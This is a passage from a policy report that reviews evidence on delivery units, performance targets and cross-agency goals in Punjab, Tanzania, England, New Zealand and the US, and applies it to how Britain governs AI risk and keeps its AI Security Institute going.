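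A cluster usually turned red after a bad month, perhaps because several teachers were ill, and then recovered within about four months. Clusters that officials had not flagged recovered from their own bad months in the same way. This is reversion to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more normal ones. Anyone who watched only the red clusters would repeatedly see a reprimand followed by an improvement, which gave the officials running the scheme an understandable reason to think it worked.

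Because every cluster was in the scheme, the researchers could measure only the effect of extra flags, not of the scheme as a whole. Fear of a flag might have kept all the supervisors working harder, though Gulzar and colleagues think it more likely that officials did not respond to the punishments at all. Teacher attendance already averaged above 90 per cent, which left little room for improvement. DeliverEd and the World Bank funded the study, and neither had an obvious reason to want a negative result.

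An earlier version of *Command and Can't Control* found that head teachers, by contrast, had a significant effect on the same results. Punjab might therefore have gained more by using its data to put good head teachers in the schools that needed them.

### Real gains and gaming in Tanzania

Tanzania's Big Results Now programme, which began in 2013, shows that real improvement and gaming can happen together. Its education scheme publicly ranked schools by exam results, nationally and within each district. By 2016 the average pass rate had risen from under 30 per cent to 69 per cent, according to a presentation by Cilliers, Mbiti and Zeitlin (2018), *Accountability and school performance*. But the RISE Programme, an education research project, reports that the primary pass rate had been 70 per cent in 2006 before falling to 31 per cent in 2012. The scheme therefore started at a low point, and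 the pass rate returned to about its 2006 level.

*Can Public Rankings Improve School Performance?* (Cilliers, Mbiti and Zeitlin, 2020) estimates the effect of the rankings by comparing schools at the bottom of their district with those in the middle, which faced less pressure, using results for every school from 2011 to 2016. Learning improved in the bottom fifth of schools. In the bottom tenth, pass rates rose by six percentage points more than in the middle schools, a gap that had not appeared before the reform. This is much smaller than the overall rise of about 40 points, but it does not measure the effect of the whole programme, since the middle schools may have improved because of it too.

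The schools also kept some pupils out of the exam year. Suppose a school has 30 pupils in that year and nine would pass, a rate of 30 per cent. If it holds back six who would fail, nine of the remaining 24 pass, and the rate rises to 37.5 per cent without any pupil learning more. Holding pupils back cannot explain the whole gain, because the number who passed also rose, by an average of 1.8 per school, or 21 per cent. Researchers could separate the two effects only because they had the number of passes as well as the rate.

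### What the development banks found

Development banks have been more positive. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Delivery Units Deliver?* (2018) reviewed 14 governments in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2007 to 2018 and concluded that units had helped improve management and results "under certain preconditions". The bank wrote the review as part of its own programme for strengthening the centre of government, so it was assessing a type of reform it supported.

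The World Bank's *Driving for delivery* (2016), an article on a bank conference about delivery units, treated them as a promising innovation that other countries might adapt. Among the best known was Malaysia's Performance Management and Delivery Unit, founded in 2009, which had about 100 staff, more than twice as many as Blair's unit. The Education Commission credits a sister unit for schools with supporting a screening programme that helped young children to read and count. This is a favourable example rather than a finding of DeliverEd's research, which studied five other countries.

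Alessandro, who runs the Buenos Aires city government's delivery office, accepts in *Governing Cities* that delivery units and targets are hard to assess rigorously, but argues that experiments and similar studies show their benefits. The best of these studies, from Tanzania and England, support him on targets. They provide less evidence on delivery units, because the researchers measured the effect of rankings, ratings and sanctions.

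### Attention, data and pressure

A delivery unit usually brings three changes at once. The leader pays attention to a few goals, ministries collect better data, and officials face more pressure to perform. A study of all three together cannot show which of them a government needs.

A leader's attention seems to help most with work that a few senior people can finish. In Ghana and Jordan, ministers' interest brought agencies together and moved laws and budgets along. Bell and colleagues found much less change among teachers and local officials, whom the leader's attention seldom reached.

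Data helps when people use it to find out what is wrong. A survey in Ghana covered 174 district education offices and more than 1,000 head teachers. Teacher absence averaged 13 per cent, and was about three percentage points lower in districts that scored one standard deviation (a typical gap between districts) higher on solving problems. Districts that relied more on top-down accountability had higher absence. These are only correlations, and well-run districts may simply do more problem-solving. Punjab had excellent monthly data, but it mainly went up to senior officials, who used it to reprimand people.

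Better data collection alone can also change a figure. If ministries make it easier to report AI incidents, the number of reports will probably rise even if AI systems are no more dangerous than before. A minister who had promised fewer incidents would then appear to be failing because reporting had improved.

The evidence on pressure is the most mixed. Pressure worked in English hospitals, where managers controlled staff and budgets and could lose their jobs. Public rankings worked to some extent in Tanzania, although schools gamed them. Extra pressure achieved almost nothing in Punjab. Supervisors there received reprimands from their bosses, but the scheme did not change their formal terms of employment. District leaders had lost most of their financial powers after 2016, and told researchers it was hard to answer for targets without the means to meet them. Brock reported in 2014 that Punjab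 replaced the leaders of districts that were persistently off target, but Bell and colleagues found no evidence of formal sanctions.

One explanation that fits these cases is that pressure works on people who can affect the result and have something to lose. Three countries are too few to confirm it, and they differed in many other ways.

### Easy goals and bad years

A delivery unit's success rate depends partly on which goals it takes on. If ministries would have met 16 of a unit's 20 goals anyway, the unit will report a success rate of 80 per cent even if it changes nothing. Barber claimed about the same rate for Blair's unit, whose goals were easy to measure and in fields its staff knew. The evidence on waiting times suggests that the unit probably helped, but its success rate alone cannot show how much.

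The governments of Chile and Peru took on childhood malnutrition and mathematics scores, while those of Costa Rica and Guatemala concentrated on services such as supplying medicines to hospitals or paving roads, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2018). A unit that paves roads will usually look more successful than one that tackles malnutrition, regardless of which has better staff. Similarly, the government in England met or came closer to many of its health targets but not those for reducing health inequalities, according to the King's Fund.

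The governments that adopt units are not typical either. Punjab had spent a decade improving its school data and teacher recruitment before its scheme began. Neighbouring Sindh, where politics was more divided and officials owed their posts to political loyalty, did not make the same commitment. If researchers had compared the two provinces, they might have credited the scheme with the effects of advantages that Punjab already had.

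Leaders also tend to start a reform when things are going badly. Tanzania's pass rate had collapsed, and Punjab's officials flagged schools after a poor month, so some recovery was likely anyway in both cases. The studies of English waiting times, Tanzanian rankings and Punjabi flags use comparison groups mainly to remove this effect. The development banks' more favourable accounts rely on examples that are more exposed to it.

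### From hospitals and schools to AI

Together, the studies support targets for simple services that managers can change, provided someone independent checks the figures. They also support using a delivery unit to get a few central bodies to agree and act. They do not support the idea that a leader's regular meetings will change how thousands of people do complicated work.

Much of what Britain still has to do on AI is work for central government. Ministers have to name an owner for incident reports, decide whether to introduce a bill and settle which ministry leads in an emergency. These tasks are more like Ghana's policy frameworks and Jordan's curriculum law than teaching a child to read, so it is reasonable to expect a delivery unit to help with them. But Ghana met all 12 of its first-year targets and nobody showed that pupils had benefited. A British minister could also complete a list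 of AI reforms without making anybody safer.

Response times to AI incidents are closer to hospital waits, but a faster response matters only if it limits the harm. Patients care about the wait itself, so a shorter one benefits them even if nothing else improves. Propper, Sutton and colleagues suggest in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* that targets may work where people widely agree that performance must improve. Ministries may agree that responses should be quick and still disagree about whether to disconnect a hospital or order a company to act.

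Adversaries can also adapt to targets for handling security risks. Attackers who learn that officials assess reports within three days could do their damage in two, whereas a hospital's four-hour target doesn't change how an illness develops.

Officials could game targets on AI risk by leaving out difficult cases. If they had to assess 90 per cent of incident reports within three days, they could mark the difficult ones as "awaiting information" and stop counting them, much as Scotland left some patients off its published waiting list. The AI Security Institute could raise the reported share of models it tests by leaving out those whose developers refuse access, as Tanzanian schools left out weak pupils. To guard against this, officials outside the ministries would need to see every report and model, including those omitted from the published figures, and recalculate the result.

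Researchers could check the English figures against admissions records and the Tanzanian figures against the number of pupils who passed, but no such check exists for a catastrophe that has not happened. The English result is therefore evidence only that a target might improve a response that ministries can rehearse.

A randomised trial could test whether targets and reviews improve responses to AI attacks or only the reported figures. The government could randomly assign hospital trusts and councils to four groups. The first would carry on as usual. Organisations in the second would receive regular data on how quickly they dealt with simulated AI attacks. The third group would get the same data plus a quarterly review with a minister, and the fourth would also have its results published and its managers held to account for them. After a year, every organisation would face an unannounced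 simulated attack of a kind that none had practised, and outsiders who did not know its group would score its response. Comparing the groups would separate the effects of data, ministerial attention and public accountability.

If half of organisations would contain the attack in time without help, and the full scheme raised this to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 90 organisations in each group of the trial for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. England's 155 hospital trusts are too few even for two groups, so councils would have to take part too. Detecting smaller differences, such as that between data alone and data with a minister's review, would take many more organisations.

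Ministers could test whether a delivery unit improves results even though Britain has only one Cabinet Office. They could draw up 40 AI commitments, pick 20 at random for the unit to track, and have the National Audit Office judge two years later how many of each 20 the government had met. Picking at random would prevent the unit from choosing easy goals. The result could still mislead if officials took time from the other 20 commitments to work on the tracked ones, because the unit would look effective while the government as a whole achieved no more.

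## Whether ministries keep shared commitments when their interests differ

Studies of hospitals and schools are a limited guide to whether ministries keep joint promises, because a minister who shares a target may depend on a colleague who has other uses for the money. New Zealand's ten results, which began in 2012, and the cross-agency goals required by a 2010 US law are closer comparisons. Auditors, journalists and officials have followed both for years.

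### New Zealand's results in figures

The table covers nine measures from six of the ten results. Most of the starting points and targets come from Scott and Boyd, who evaluated the programme for the government. Most of the outcomes come from *Govt likely to miss violent crime target*, which RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, published in March 2017, three months before many of the targets were due. The rheumatic fever figures are from the NZ Herald.

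| Measure | Starting point | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-year-olds with a school-leaving qualification | 74% | 85% by 2017 | 85.2% |
| People aged 25 to 34 with an advanced trade qualification, diploma or degree | 52% | 55% by 2017, raised to 60% by 2018 | 57.2% |
| Children who had attended early childhood education before school | 94.7% | 98% by 2017 | 96.7% |
| Eight-month-olds with all their vaccinations | 83% | 95% by 2017 | 93 to 94% |
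| Rheumatic fever cases per 100,000 people | About 4 | 1.4 by mid-2017 | 3.4, after a low of 2.4 in 2015 |
| Youth crime | 2011 level | 5% lower by 2017, changed to 25% lower | 32% lower |
| Total crime | 2011 level | 15% lower by 2017, changed to 20% lower by 2018 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 2011 level | 20% lower by 2017 | 2% lower |
| Reoffending rate | Level at the start | 25% lower by 2017 | 4.4% lower |

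Every measure had improved, but only school qualifications and youth crime had reached the target then in force. The government's own count was higher because it included forecasts. In Scoop's *Strong Better Public Service results* (2017), a ministerial press release, State Services Minister Paula Bennett said seven of eleven targets were on track and the other four needed more work.

Some of Scott and Boyd's claims look too generous beside the figures in the table. They wrote that the programme had halved both the number of children missing early childhood education and the number with rheumatic fever. The share of children missing out fell from 5.3 to 3.3 per cent, a drop of just over a third. The rate of rheumatic fever fell by 15 per cent overall, and at its lowest was about 40 per cent below where it started.

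The first result is missing from the table because the government changed its target halfway. Agencies were moving long-term jobseekers off benefits so quickly that they expected to reach the target of 55,000 people in 2015, two years early. In 2014 ministers replaced this with a broader goal of cutting the number of working-age people on any main benefit by 25 per cent, from 295,000 to about 220,000, by June 2018. Scott and Boyd credit the ministers with choosing a harder task when they could have declared success. But Te Puni Kōkiri's *Better Public Services Results For Māori 2011–2016* (2017) reported that the number had fallen by only 5.3 per cent by March 2016, about a fifth of the planned cut, after more than two-fifths of the time had passed.

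Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori affairs, also calculated separate figures for Māori, which the official updates mostly left out. It expected Māori to reach fewer than half of the targets on time. The share of young Māori adults with advanced qualifications had generally fallen while the national share rose. A British target for the average response time to AI incidents could similarly hide slow responses in small councils.

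### How much the shared targets explain

New Zealand applied the scheme to the whole country at once, so researchers had no equivalent of Scotland to compare it with. Scott and Boyd instead compared the results with past trends, which is more convincing for some goals than for others.

Vaccination rates barely changed from 2005 to 2012 and then jumped. Scott and Boyd put the starting rate at 83 per cent, which would mean the share of unvaccinated babies fell by about 60 per cent. The health minister put it at 86 per cent, according to Scoop's *Immunisation and rheumatic fever prevention are priorities* (2017), which would mean a fall of just over half. Either would be a large gain. The rheumatic fever rate missed its target but was still better than officials' forecast that it would rise to 5 by 2017.

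Other gains partly continued earlier trends. Officials had forecast that participation in early childhood education would reach 95.8 per cent by 2017 without the scheme, so only 0.9 points of the two-point rise exceeded the forecast. Crime had been falling by about 1 per cent a year, which would account for five or six points of the 14-point fall.

Scott and Boyd argue that none of the other explanations they consider, including earlier policies and gaming, could account for all ten improvements. But the improvements could have had different causes. Earlier work may have helped immunisation, as some officials told them, while crime was falling anyway. Police could also have lowered recorded crime by dealing with minor offences informally, although Scott and Boyd found no sign of systematic gaming.

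Scott and Boyd both worked for the State Services Commission, and Boyd had worked on the programme itself. This gave them access that outsiders would have struggled to get, but it may also have affected what they emphasised. Their account of the crime result includes the large fall in youth crime but no figure for violent crime. *Determined to succeed* (Scott and Boyd, 2023), a later journal article, again reported better outcomes in all ten problems. An independent team could have tested the programme more fairly by following similar problems that the cabinet had not chosen.

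### When one goal works against another

The reoffending target was missed partly because of progress on the crime target. As fewer people committed a first or minor offence, a larger share of those going through the courts were serious repeat offenders.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 1,000 offenders, of whom 700 are low-risk and 300 are high-risk. If 20 per cent of the low-risk group and 60 per cent of the high-risk group reoffend, there are 320 reoffenders, a reoffending rate of 32 per cent. If the police then keep 300 of the low-risk group out of crime altogether, 260 of the remaining 700 reoffend. The number of reoffenders has fallen by 19 per cent, but the rate has risen to 37 per cent.

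In New Zealand the number of reoffenders had fallen by 26 per cent, but ministers were still failing on the existing measure when the government decided to replace it with one based on the whole population. The new measure may be better, but outsiders had good reason to be wary of the change. Targets for AI incidents could run into the same difficulty. If ministries became good at preventing simple incidents, the remaining ones would be harder to assess, and the share that officials assessed within three days could fall.

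Interests conflicted more directly over the goal of making government easier for businesses to deal with. Agencies were on course to meet their target until the government passed a health and safety law that added to businesses' costs. Ministers may well have been right to put workers' safety first. Officials responded by involving businesses more in designing new rules, but the law still undid some of the agencies' progress.

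This is the closest New Zealand came to the conflict between growth and safety in AI policy. Suppose the British government set a shared target for using AI in public services, and ministers later required independent tests of every model. The tests would probably slow adoption, and officials who missed the target would not be at fault.

Development Asia's *Driving Better Results from Public Services in New Zealand*, a set of slides on the reforms, lists problems more bluntly than Scott and Boyd do. Ministers and officials had strong incentives not to act in the collective interest, some targets were poorly specified, and leaders struggled to get things done through influence when they could not give orders.

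Efforts to reduce rheumatic fever show what cooperation between agencies can add and how easily the gains can be lost. The health ministry first tried better screening and then awareness campaigns, and each reduced cases only slightly. Officials had known for some time that overcrowded homes raised the risk, but health and housing agencies kept separate records. Because they were so far from the target, the agencies agreed to combine their data, and a partnership in Auckland began helping families at risk move into government-supported housing. Scott and Boyd report that new cases fell by 45 per cent in six months.

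The fall did not last everywhere. By June 2016 only four of the 11 health boards with high rates had met an interim target, or five after corrections to the data, the NZ Herald reported. The rate had risen in the Auckland and Waitematā boards, which each served part of the city. In 2017 the government halved prevention funding to NZ$5 million a year and replaced the target with new ones on pregnancy care and children's hospital admissions.

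### What American auditors found

The United States has no equivalent of New Zealand's ten graphs, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, has repeatedly reviewed the country's cross-agency goals. In September 2025 GAO counted how many of its recommendations on the law behind those goals the government had carried out. Agencies had implemented 51 of the 53 addressed to them and dealt with the other two in another way. OMB, the White House's budget office, had not fully implemented 18 of its 61, about 30 per cent.

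Fifteen of those 18 concerned work that crosses agency boundaries, which OMB is supposed to coordinate. The total makes the failure look broader than it is, because 11 concern a single unfinished task, a full inventory of federal programmes. GAO says the framework has made goals clearer and public reporting more consistent, but that its overall effect has been uneven.

The law requires goals in five areas of management, but in 2022 OMB set none for information technology or federal property. Government Executive's *OMB Failing to Set Cross-Agency IT Management Goals, Report Says* (2023) reported that officials disputed some of GAO's conclusions, arguing that other targets already contained technology goals. That may be true, but a goal inside another goal can easily lack its own owner and review.

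The newest set is even less clear. In December 2025 the White House published eight goals and 30 objectives for managing the government. According to GAO, by June 2026 OMB had not said which of them were the cross-agency goals that the law requires, published details of how agencies would carry them out, or answered GAO's questions.

A second GAO report from June 2026 collects the views of 14 people: five former OMB officials, four former goal leaders and five outside specialists. GAO did not verify their statements or present their opinions as representative. Many had helped run the scheme. One of the specialists, John Kamensky, also wrote the main study of the first full set of goals, so the report and that study are not fully independent.

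Participants wanted goals to have named leaders and dedicated funding, and one called the funding a "game changer". They also wanted career officials to help choose the goals, and agencies to build the work into their normal operations. One participant said that change "cannot be a center-of-government initiative".

### Goals that moved and goals that stalled

The participants' favourite example was infrastructure permitting, the environmental reviews and approvals that a large project needs from several agencies. *Cross-Agency Collaboration* (Kamensky, 2017) found that attempts to coordinate this work lagged until it became a shared goal with clear leaders and $4.75 million for coordination. But Congress had also created a permanent council for permitting in 2015, so the shared goal may explain only part of the progress.

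The customer service goal, which was to make federal services easier to use, was another favourite. Participants thought it gained momentum because senior leaders backed it in public and career officials helped to plan it. It also received $2.5 million. Kamensky reports that this goal and one on science education began to show more progress in 2016, when each got a full-time staff member. The money and the staff arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped customer service more.

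It is easier to claim momentum on a shared goal than to show results. OMB's later goal for customer service was for all the main service providers to have staff with the right skills by the end of the 2024 financial year, but it did not specify the skills or how to measure them. GAO concluded in 2025 that OMB could not assess progress. A former OMB official praised the goals on security clearances, the background checks for people with access to secrets, for keeping their momentum across administrations, but GAO has listed the clearance process as a high-risk area since 2018.

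Some of the goals that stalled had no full-time staff. For others, political leaders had chosen the goal with little advice from the officials who would do the work, and agencies were unsure what the Office of Management and Budget expected of them. Several goals were so broad that nobody could tell how much progress agencies had made.

The American record also depends on which goals the White House picked. Kamensky writes that it looked for goals where agencies already had the authority to act, the work was to carry out a policy rather than develop one, and little new money was needed. These criteria leave out many of the subjects on which ministries disagree most. New Zealand similarly favoured problems on which agencies had already worked together. Britain's proposal that AI developers report incidents would fail at least the first two American criteria, because no ministry can compel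 developers to report and ministers are still deciding on the policy. Agreeing which ministry leads in an emergency would come much closer to meeting the criteria.

### The conditions that recur

Accounts from both countries favour dedicated money and staff, and the amounts can be small. The American goals that got a few million dollars or one full-time official seem to have moved faster, but most of the evidence comes from people who worked on them. New Zealand's justice ministry, police and prison service went further and pooled part of their budgets in a fund that reached about NZ$100 million in 2016. They used it to test ideas that no single agency would have paid for. But with the same fund, the same agencies achieved a big fall in youth crime and only small falls in violent crime and reoffending. There is reasonably good evidence that shared money gets joint work started, but only weak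 evidence that it produces the results.

Scott and Boyd thought groups did best when two or three agencies took the main decisions, but the number of agencies involved in each result shows no clear pattern. Three agencies shared the school qualifications target and met it, while three shared the rheumatic fever target and missed it badly. The ten agencies working on services for businesses had the most trouble, but they also had a muddled target and little experience of working together. A small core group is sensible, though the evidence for it is mostly Scott and Boyd's judgement, as insiders, about ten cases.

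There is strong evidence that regular public reports expose failure. Because New Zealand's ministers had promised to publish the numbers, RNZ could report that violent crime had fallen by only 2 per cent. American updates were irregular under several administrations, and GAO found it difficult to compare the goals' results with OMB's plans. In Britain, PublicTechnology's *top 75 focused programme delivered 29 services to great standard minister reveals* (2025) reported that a cross-government programme to improve online services had brought 29 up to the "great" standard, against a target of 50. The government had already decided to close the programme. It is less certain that publication makes ministries try harder, since New Zealand published its figures every six months and violent crime hardly fell.

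**Ownership inside the ministries.** Local managers from four New Zealand agencies met in the Hutt Valley, near Wellington, to find ways to reduce crime. They came up with ten small changes, including video links to the court and a mobile office, and the government extended the workshops nationally in 2013. This fits what the former American officials told GAO, and the finding in Ghana and Jordan that centrally led work seldom reached teachers. The evidence for local control is moderate, because it comes from several countries but nobody has compared similar goals with and without it.

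Officials describe having a way to settle disputes as a condition in both the successes and the failures, although no study has measured its effect. New Zealand's groups of ministers settled some conflicts, but the authority of officials below them also mattered. In the work on services for businesses, officials in the working groups had so little power that they referred most decisions to the chief executives, and progress was slow.

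Britain's AI Cabinet Committee would face the same problem if every disagreement between the business and interior ministries had to wait for the Prime Minister to settle it. Ministers could agree in advance what a duty officer may decide during an incident, such as which ministry leads and who contacts the developer, and make the decisions that trade off safety against growth themselves.

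## Whether a priority outlasts the leader who set it

A rule about which ministry leads in an emergency is useful only if it is still in force when the emergency comes. Prime ministers usually set cross-government priorities themselves, and their successors often want different ones. Delivery units offer the best record of what happens to priorities after a leader leaves, because many governments copied one design and several have already abandoned it.

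### How long delivery units last

Gold (2017), in *Tracking delivery*, compared delivery units around the world for the Institute for Government, largely by interviewing people who had worked in or advised them. Units were supporting heads of government in some 25 countries. Public Finance Focus' *Delivery units not inherently effective, says UK think-tank IfG* put the number of units at 31, more than half of them less than two years old.

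Eight units had closed since 2014. Gold names Australia, Chile, Tanzania and Wales, and the study's map also shows closures in those years in Mongolia, the Brazilian states of Minas Gerais and São Paulo, and the US state of Maryland, which set up a successor straight away. The map gives dates, some of them approximate, for 15 units that had closed or were closing by 2017. Their median lifespan was four years, about one electoral term. That understates how long units usually last, because it leaves out those still running, such as Malaysia's, which was then eight years old.

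| Unit | Years | Main difficulty Gold describes |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2004–05 | The vice-president saw it as a threat and lobbied for its closure |
| Sierra Leone | 2008–10 | Unclear remit; many senior advisers and too few analysts |
| Jordan | 2010–c. 2013 | Took on so many projects that senior officials lost interest |
| Chile | 2010–14 | The incoming government dropped it |
| Wales | 2011–16 | Opponents attacked its secrecy and its cost |
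| Tanzania | 2013–17 | Only 37 per cent of posts filled after a year; the president's review meetings stopped |
| Australia | 2003–15 | Ministries were slow to answer once they saw little backing from the prime minister |

Some governments closed a unit soon after winning power, because it didn't suit the new leader or seemed to belong to the old one. Other units faded before they closed, as the leader stopped paying attention, experienced people left, and officials in the ministries noticed. A former member of Blair's unit told Gold that once civil servants suspect you no longer have the prime minister's ear, "then it's over".

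A fading unit can do more harm than having no unit, because people assume that somebody is still checking. Australia's unit was monitoring a home insulation programme in which four workers died. Neither the unit nor a second monitoring body had raised problems with the programme's design or early stages. A Royal Commission found in 2014 that every traffic-light report before the second phase had been green.

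Dunton (2017), in *New research*, lists Gold's ten warning signs. Two are that the head of the unit cannot reach the leader, and that review meetings become irregular, get cancelled or pass to a deputy. Others are a vague, crowded or contradictory remit, an office far from the leader, a poor balance of insiders and outsiders, too many senior posts, and high turnover. The remaining three are that ministries lack the means to supply good data and plans, nobody outside the unit feels responsible for the results, and there is no routine for checking whether the unit works. Gold did not measure how well these signs predict closure. Punjab's review meetings, for example, had no fixed schedule, but its chief minister ran them in person, usually every two or three months.

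The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce already shows one of the signs, because it both directs AI strategy and carries it out. Ontario's unit similarly led projects and tracked results, and the tracking gradually stopped because the projects were politically urgent.

### Britain's restarts

British prime ministers have closed and restarted the delivery unit several times. By 2010 Blair's unit had moved to the Treasury, was tracking far more targets than it could handle and had little political backing. David Cameron's coalition government closed it that year because it saw the unit as a tool for imposing targets from the top, and Cameron wanted to decentralise. Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible, later called the decision "a terrible mistake".

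Cameron's government set up an Implementation Unit in 2012, which kept much of the old method under a new name. Boris Johnson created a delivery unit in 10 Downing Street in 2021, after asking Barber to review how the government was delivering its priorities. Keir Starmer started a Mission Delivery Unit in 2024 and replaced it little more than a year later. If the replacement counts as new, there have been five units in 24 years. The method has lasted much longer than any of the teams using it, but each new team has had to earn the ministries' trust again.

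### Starmer's missions

Starmer's priorities had lost much of their structure before he left office. Labour won the July 2024 election with five missions, on economic growth, the health service, crime, opportunity and clean energy. Two days later Starmer said he would personally chair a board of ministers to deliver them, The Independent reported. By November the Secretaries of State were chairing the boards instead, according to a written answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament as *Departmental Coordination* (2024).

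Pat McFadden, the minister then running the Cabinet Office, described the system to MPs in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). The lead minister for each mission chaired its board, the Mission Delivery Unit in the Cabinet Office worked with them, and Starmer held stocktakes. McFadden could chase and challenge, but disputes went to the Prime Minister. He said the government had chosen not to reorganise the ministries because people become preoccupied with new names and identities instead of results.

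In December 2024 the government added six milestones to its goals, and it also had three foundations, including national security. A year later Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP on the committee, admitted that she might not be able to name most of them. By then the government had moved on to three priorities, according to Civil Service World's *From missions to milestones*: making people better off, improving the health service, and securing borders and communities.

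In September 2025 Starmer brought Darren Jones into Downing Street to oversee delivery. Jones told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the Mission Delivery Unit was closed because its work had become "a bit of a PowerPoint presentation-driven set of updates" and ministers spent their time looking at graphs instead of fixing problems. The unit had also sat outside the Prime Minister's own team, so the new unit combined staff from both.

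The mission boards lost their status as cabinet committees in November 2025. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, described them as "delivery-focused forums" in Parallel Parliament's *Mission Boards* (2025). He said in Parallel Parliament's *Mission Boards* (2026) that by early 2026 each lead minister was responsible for their own board's terms of reference and membership. No central body remained to insist that the boards meet.

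Jones told MPs that the boards were weak because the government had never given them the standing of a ministry, which was too difficult to do in its first six to nine months. Ministries kept the money and answered to Parliament for it. But the boards had mattered in the spending review, when several ministries agreed joint bids and the Treasury wrote the results into each ministry's settlement letter, reserving some sums for a single purpose. Jones had run that review, so he had an interest in its success, but the settlements remained in force after the unit had closed and the boards had lost their status.

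Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and promised his own ten-year plan. He also said he would work to the 2024 manifesto, according to Full Fact's *Government Tracker*, so he inherited Labour's promises but not necessarily the system for tracking them.

### Britain's AI institute

Britain's AI testers have been through nearly as many changes and have fared better. Rishi Sunak's government launched a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, and it became the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the Institute after the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. (The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the new name to January, but the minister responsible announced it on 14 February.)

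That minister, Kyle (2025), set out the new remit in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee. The Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his ministry. It gained a team to research criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and was told to test models from any country, whether open or closed. Kyle kept in the remit the risk that models might become dangerous without people directing them. The Institute's work became narrower, but the part that concerns frontier AI risk survived almost intact.

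The upheaval of July 2026 was larger. Two days after Burnham took office, the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it would break up the science and technology ministry, which Sunak had created in 2023. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for the Institute, AI strategy and public sector adoption.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called breaking up DSIT a mistake. Reorganising ministries can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. The AI minister now works across two ministries, and neither includes the Government Digital Service, which builds online services and houses the government's own AI developers. Dunlop also doubted that being at the centre of government would help the Digital Service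 much, since it had struggled to change other ministries when it was in the Cabinet Office.

Those objections apply more to digital services than to the Institute, which the government moved as a single body. The Institute also kept the same minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had held the AI brief under Starmer, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. It had over a hundred technical experts by October, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Its access to unreleased models is less secure than its staffing, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the arrangement has been under threat.

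AI was not a priority for Burnham when he took office. Before then, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team wanted to fit AI into their plans for decentralisation and public services, and asked whether that approach would survive an AI shock. The approach lasted about four months. After the summer's incidents and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham announced a cabinet committee and published the Institute's warning. A permanent body had kept people working on the risk while his attention was elsewhere, so they could brief him when he turned to it.

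### America's AI institute

The American counterpart changed more. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, NIST, after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. The institute had a small budget, and Congress never made it permanent by law. President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and the institute's first director left soon afterwards.

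In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center was to agree on voluntary standards and tests with companies, look for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American firms. It stayed in NIST and kept a role in testing models, but its name no longer included "safety" and its work no longer reflected the previous administration's wider concern for AI's effects on society.

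New work has also gone elsewhere. For example, the White House gave the incident-reporting process to the Department of War, although the Center may still contribute.

### Ways to make a priority last

**A law** can keep a priority in place after a leader leaves. The 2010 act behind America's cross-agency goals has survived three changes of president, though the White House budget office has followed it only in part. According to Narayan, Parliament's laws to protect children in British factories achieved little until it created an inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. Laws are also slow to correct. An act that defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them could miss a dangerous model trained with less. A short act could require the Institute to exist and publish its findings but leave its methods to its staff.

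The mission settlements are the nearest British example of money committed for several years. A ministry that must spend a sum on one purpose cannot quietly drop that purpose, but it also can't easily move the money when the problem changes. By contrast, ministers can adjust how much of November's £500 million goes to testing frontier models, so the Institute cannot rely on any particular amount.

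Career staff can carry a method from one leader to the next, though they may not keep its influence. When Maryland changed governors in 2015, the new unit kept some of the old one's staff, tools and routines. But the governor handed the review meetings to a deputy, and within seven months the unit had moved to an office eight miles from the state capital. Permanent posts also make it harder to change the mix of skills quickly, which matters in a field where the Institute competes with better-paid industry jobs. McFadden suggested bringing experts into government for six to twelve months at a time. That would bring in fresh skills, but the experts would take what they had learned when they left.

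Public reporting makes it embarrassing to abandon a goal, but new ministers can blame their predecessors. In New Zealand, a Labour-led government dropped the ten public targets early in 2018, and a National-led one introduced nine new ones in 2024. Secrecy seems to protect a priority even less. Opponents of the Welsh unit knew little about its work, so they argued about its cost. But when targets are public, ministers who replace a poor measure look as though they are hiding a failure, as happened with New Zealand's reoffending target.

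Britain's AI institute has probably survived mainly because several parties have supported it. A Conservative government founded it and two Labour prime ministers have kept it, though no law protects it. The American institute, which one party's president created by executive action, lasted about 19 months before the other party's president changed its name and purpose. Two cases are weak evidence, and parties may find it easy to support the British institute because it cannot compel anyone. Power to stop a model's release might make it more effective but also give the next government a reason to abolish it.

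### Signs that the 2026 structure is lasting

The earliest check is whether Burnham still chairs the AI Cabinet Committee. Starmer's promise to chair the mission boards lapsed within about four months, and the same point for Burnham would be the end of March 2027. Jones expected Starmer's reorganised committees to meet every four to six weeks, which is a reasonable standard for this one too. The government publishes a list of cabinet committees, so outsiders can see whether the committee still exists and who chairs it, and MPs can ask how often it has met.

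The Taskforce is based with Louise Haigh, who heads the Cabinet Office and also leads No.10 North, the Prime Minister's new office in Manchester, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. If most of the Taskforce ended up far from the ministers it has to persuade, that would be another of Gold's warning signs.

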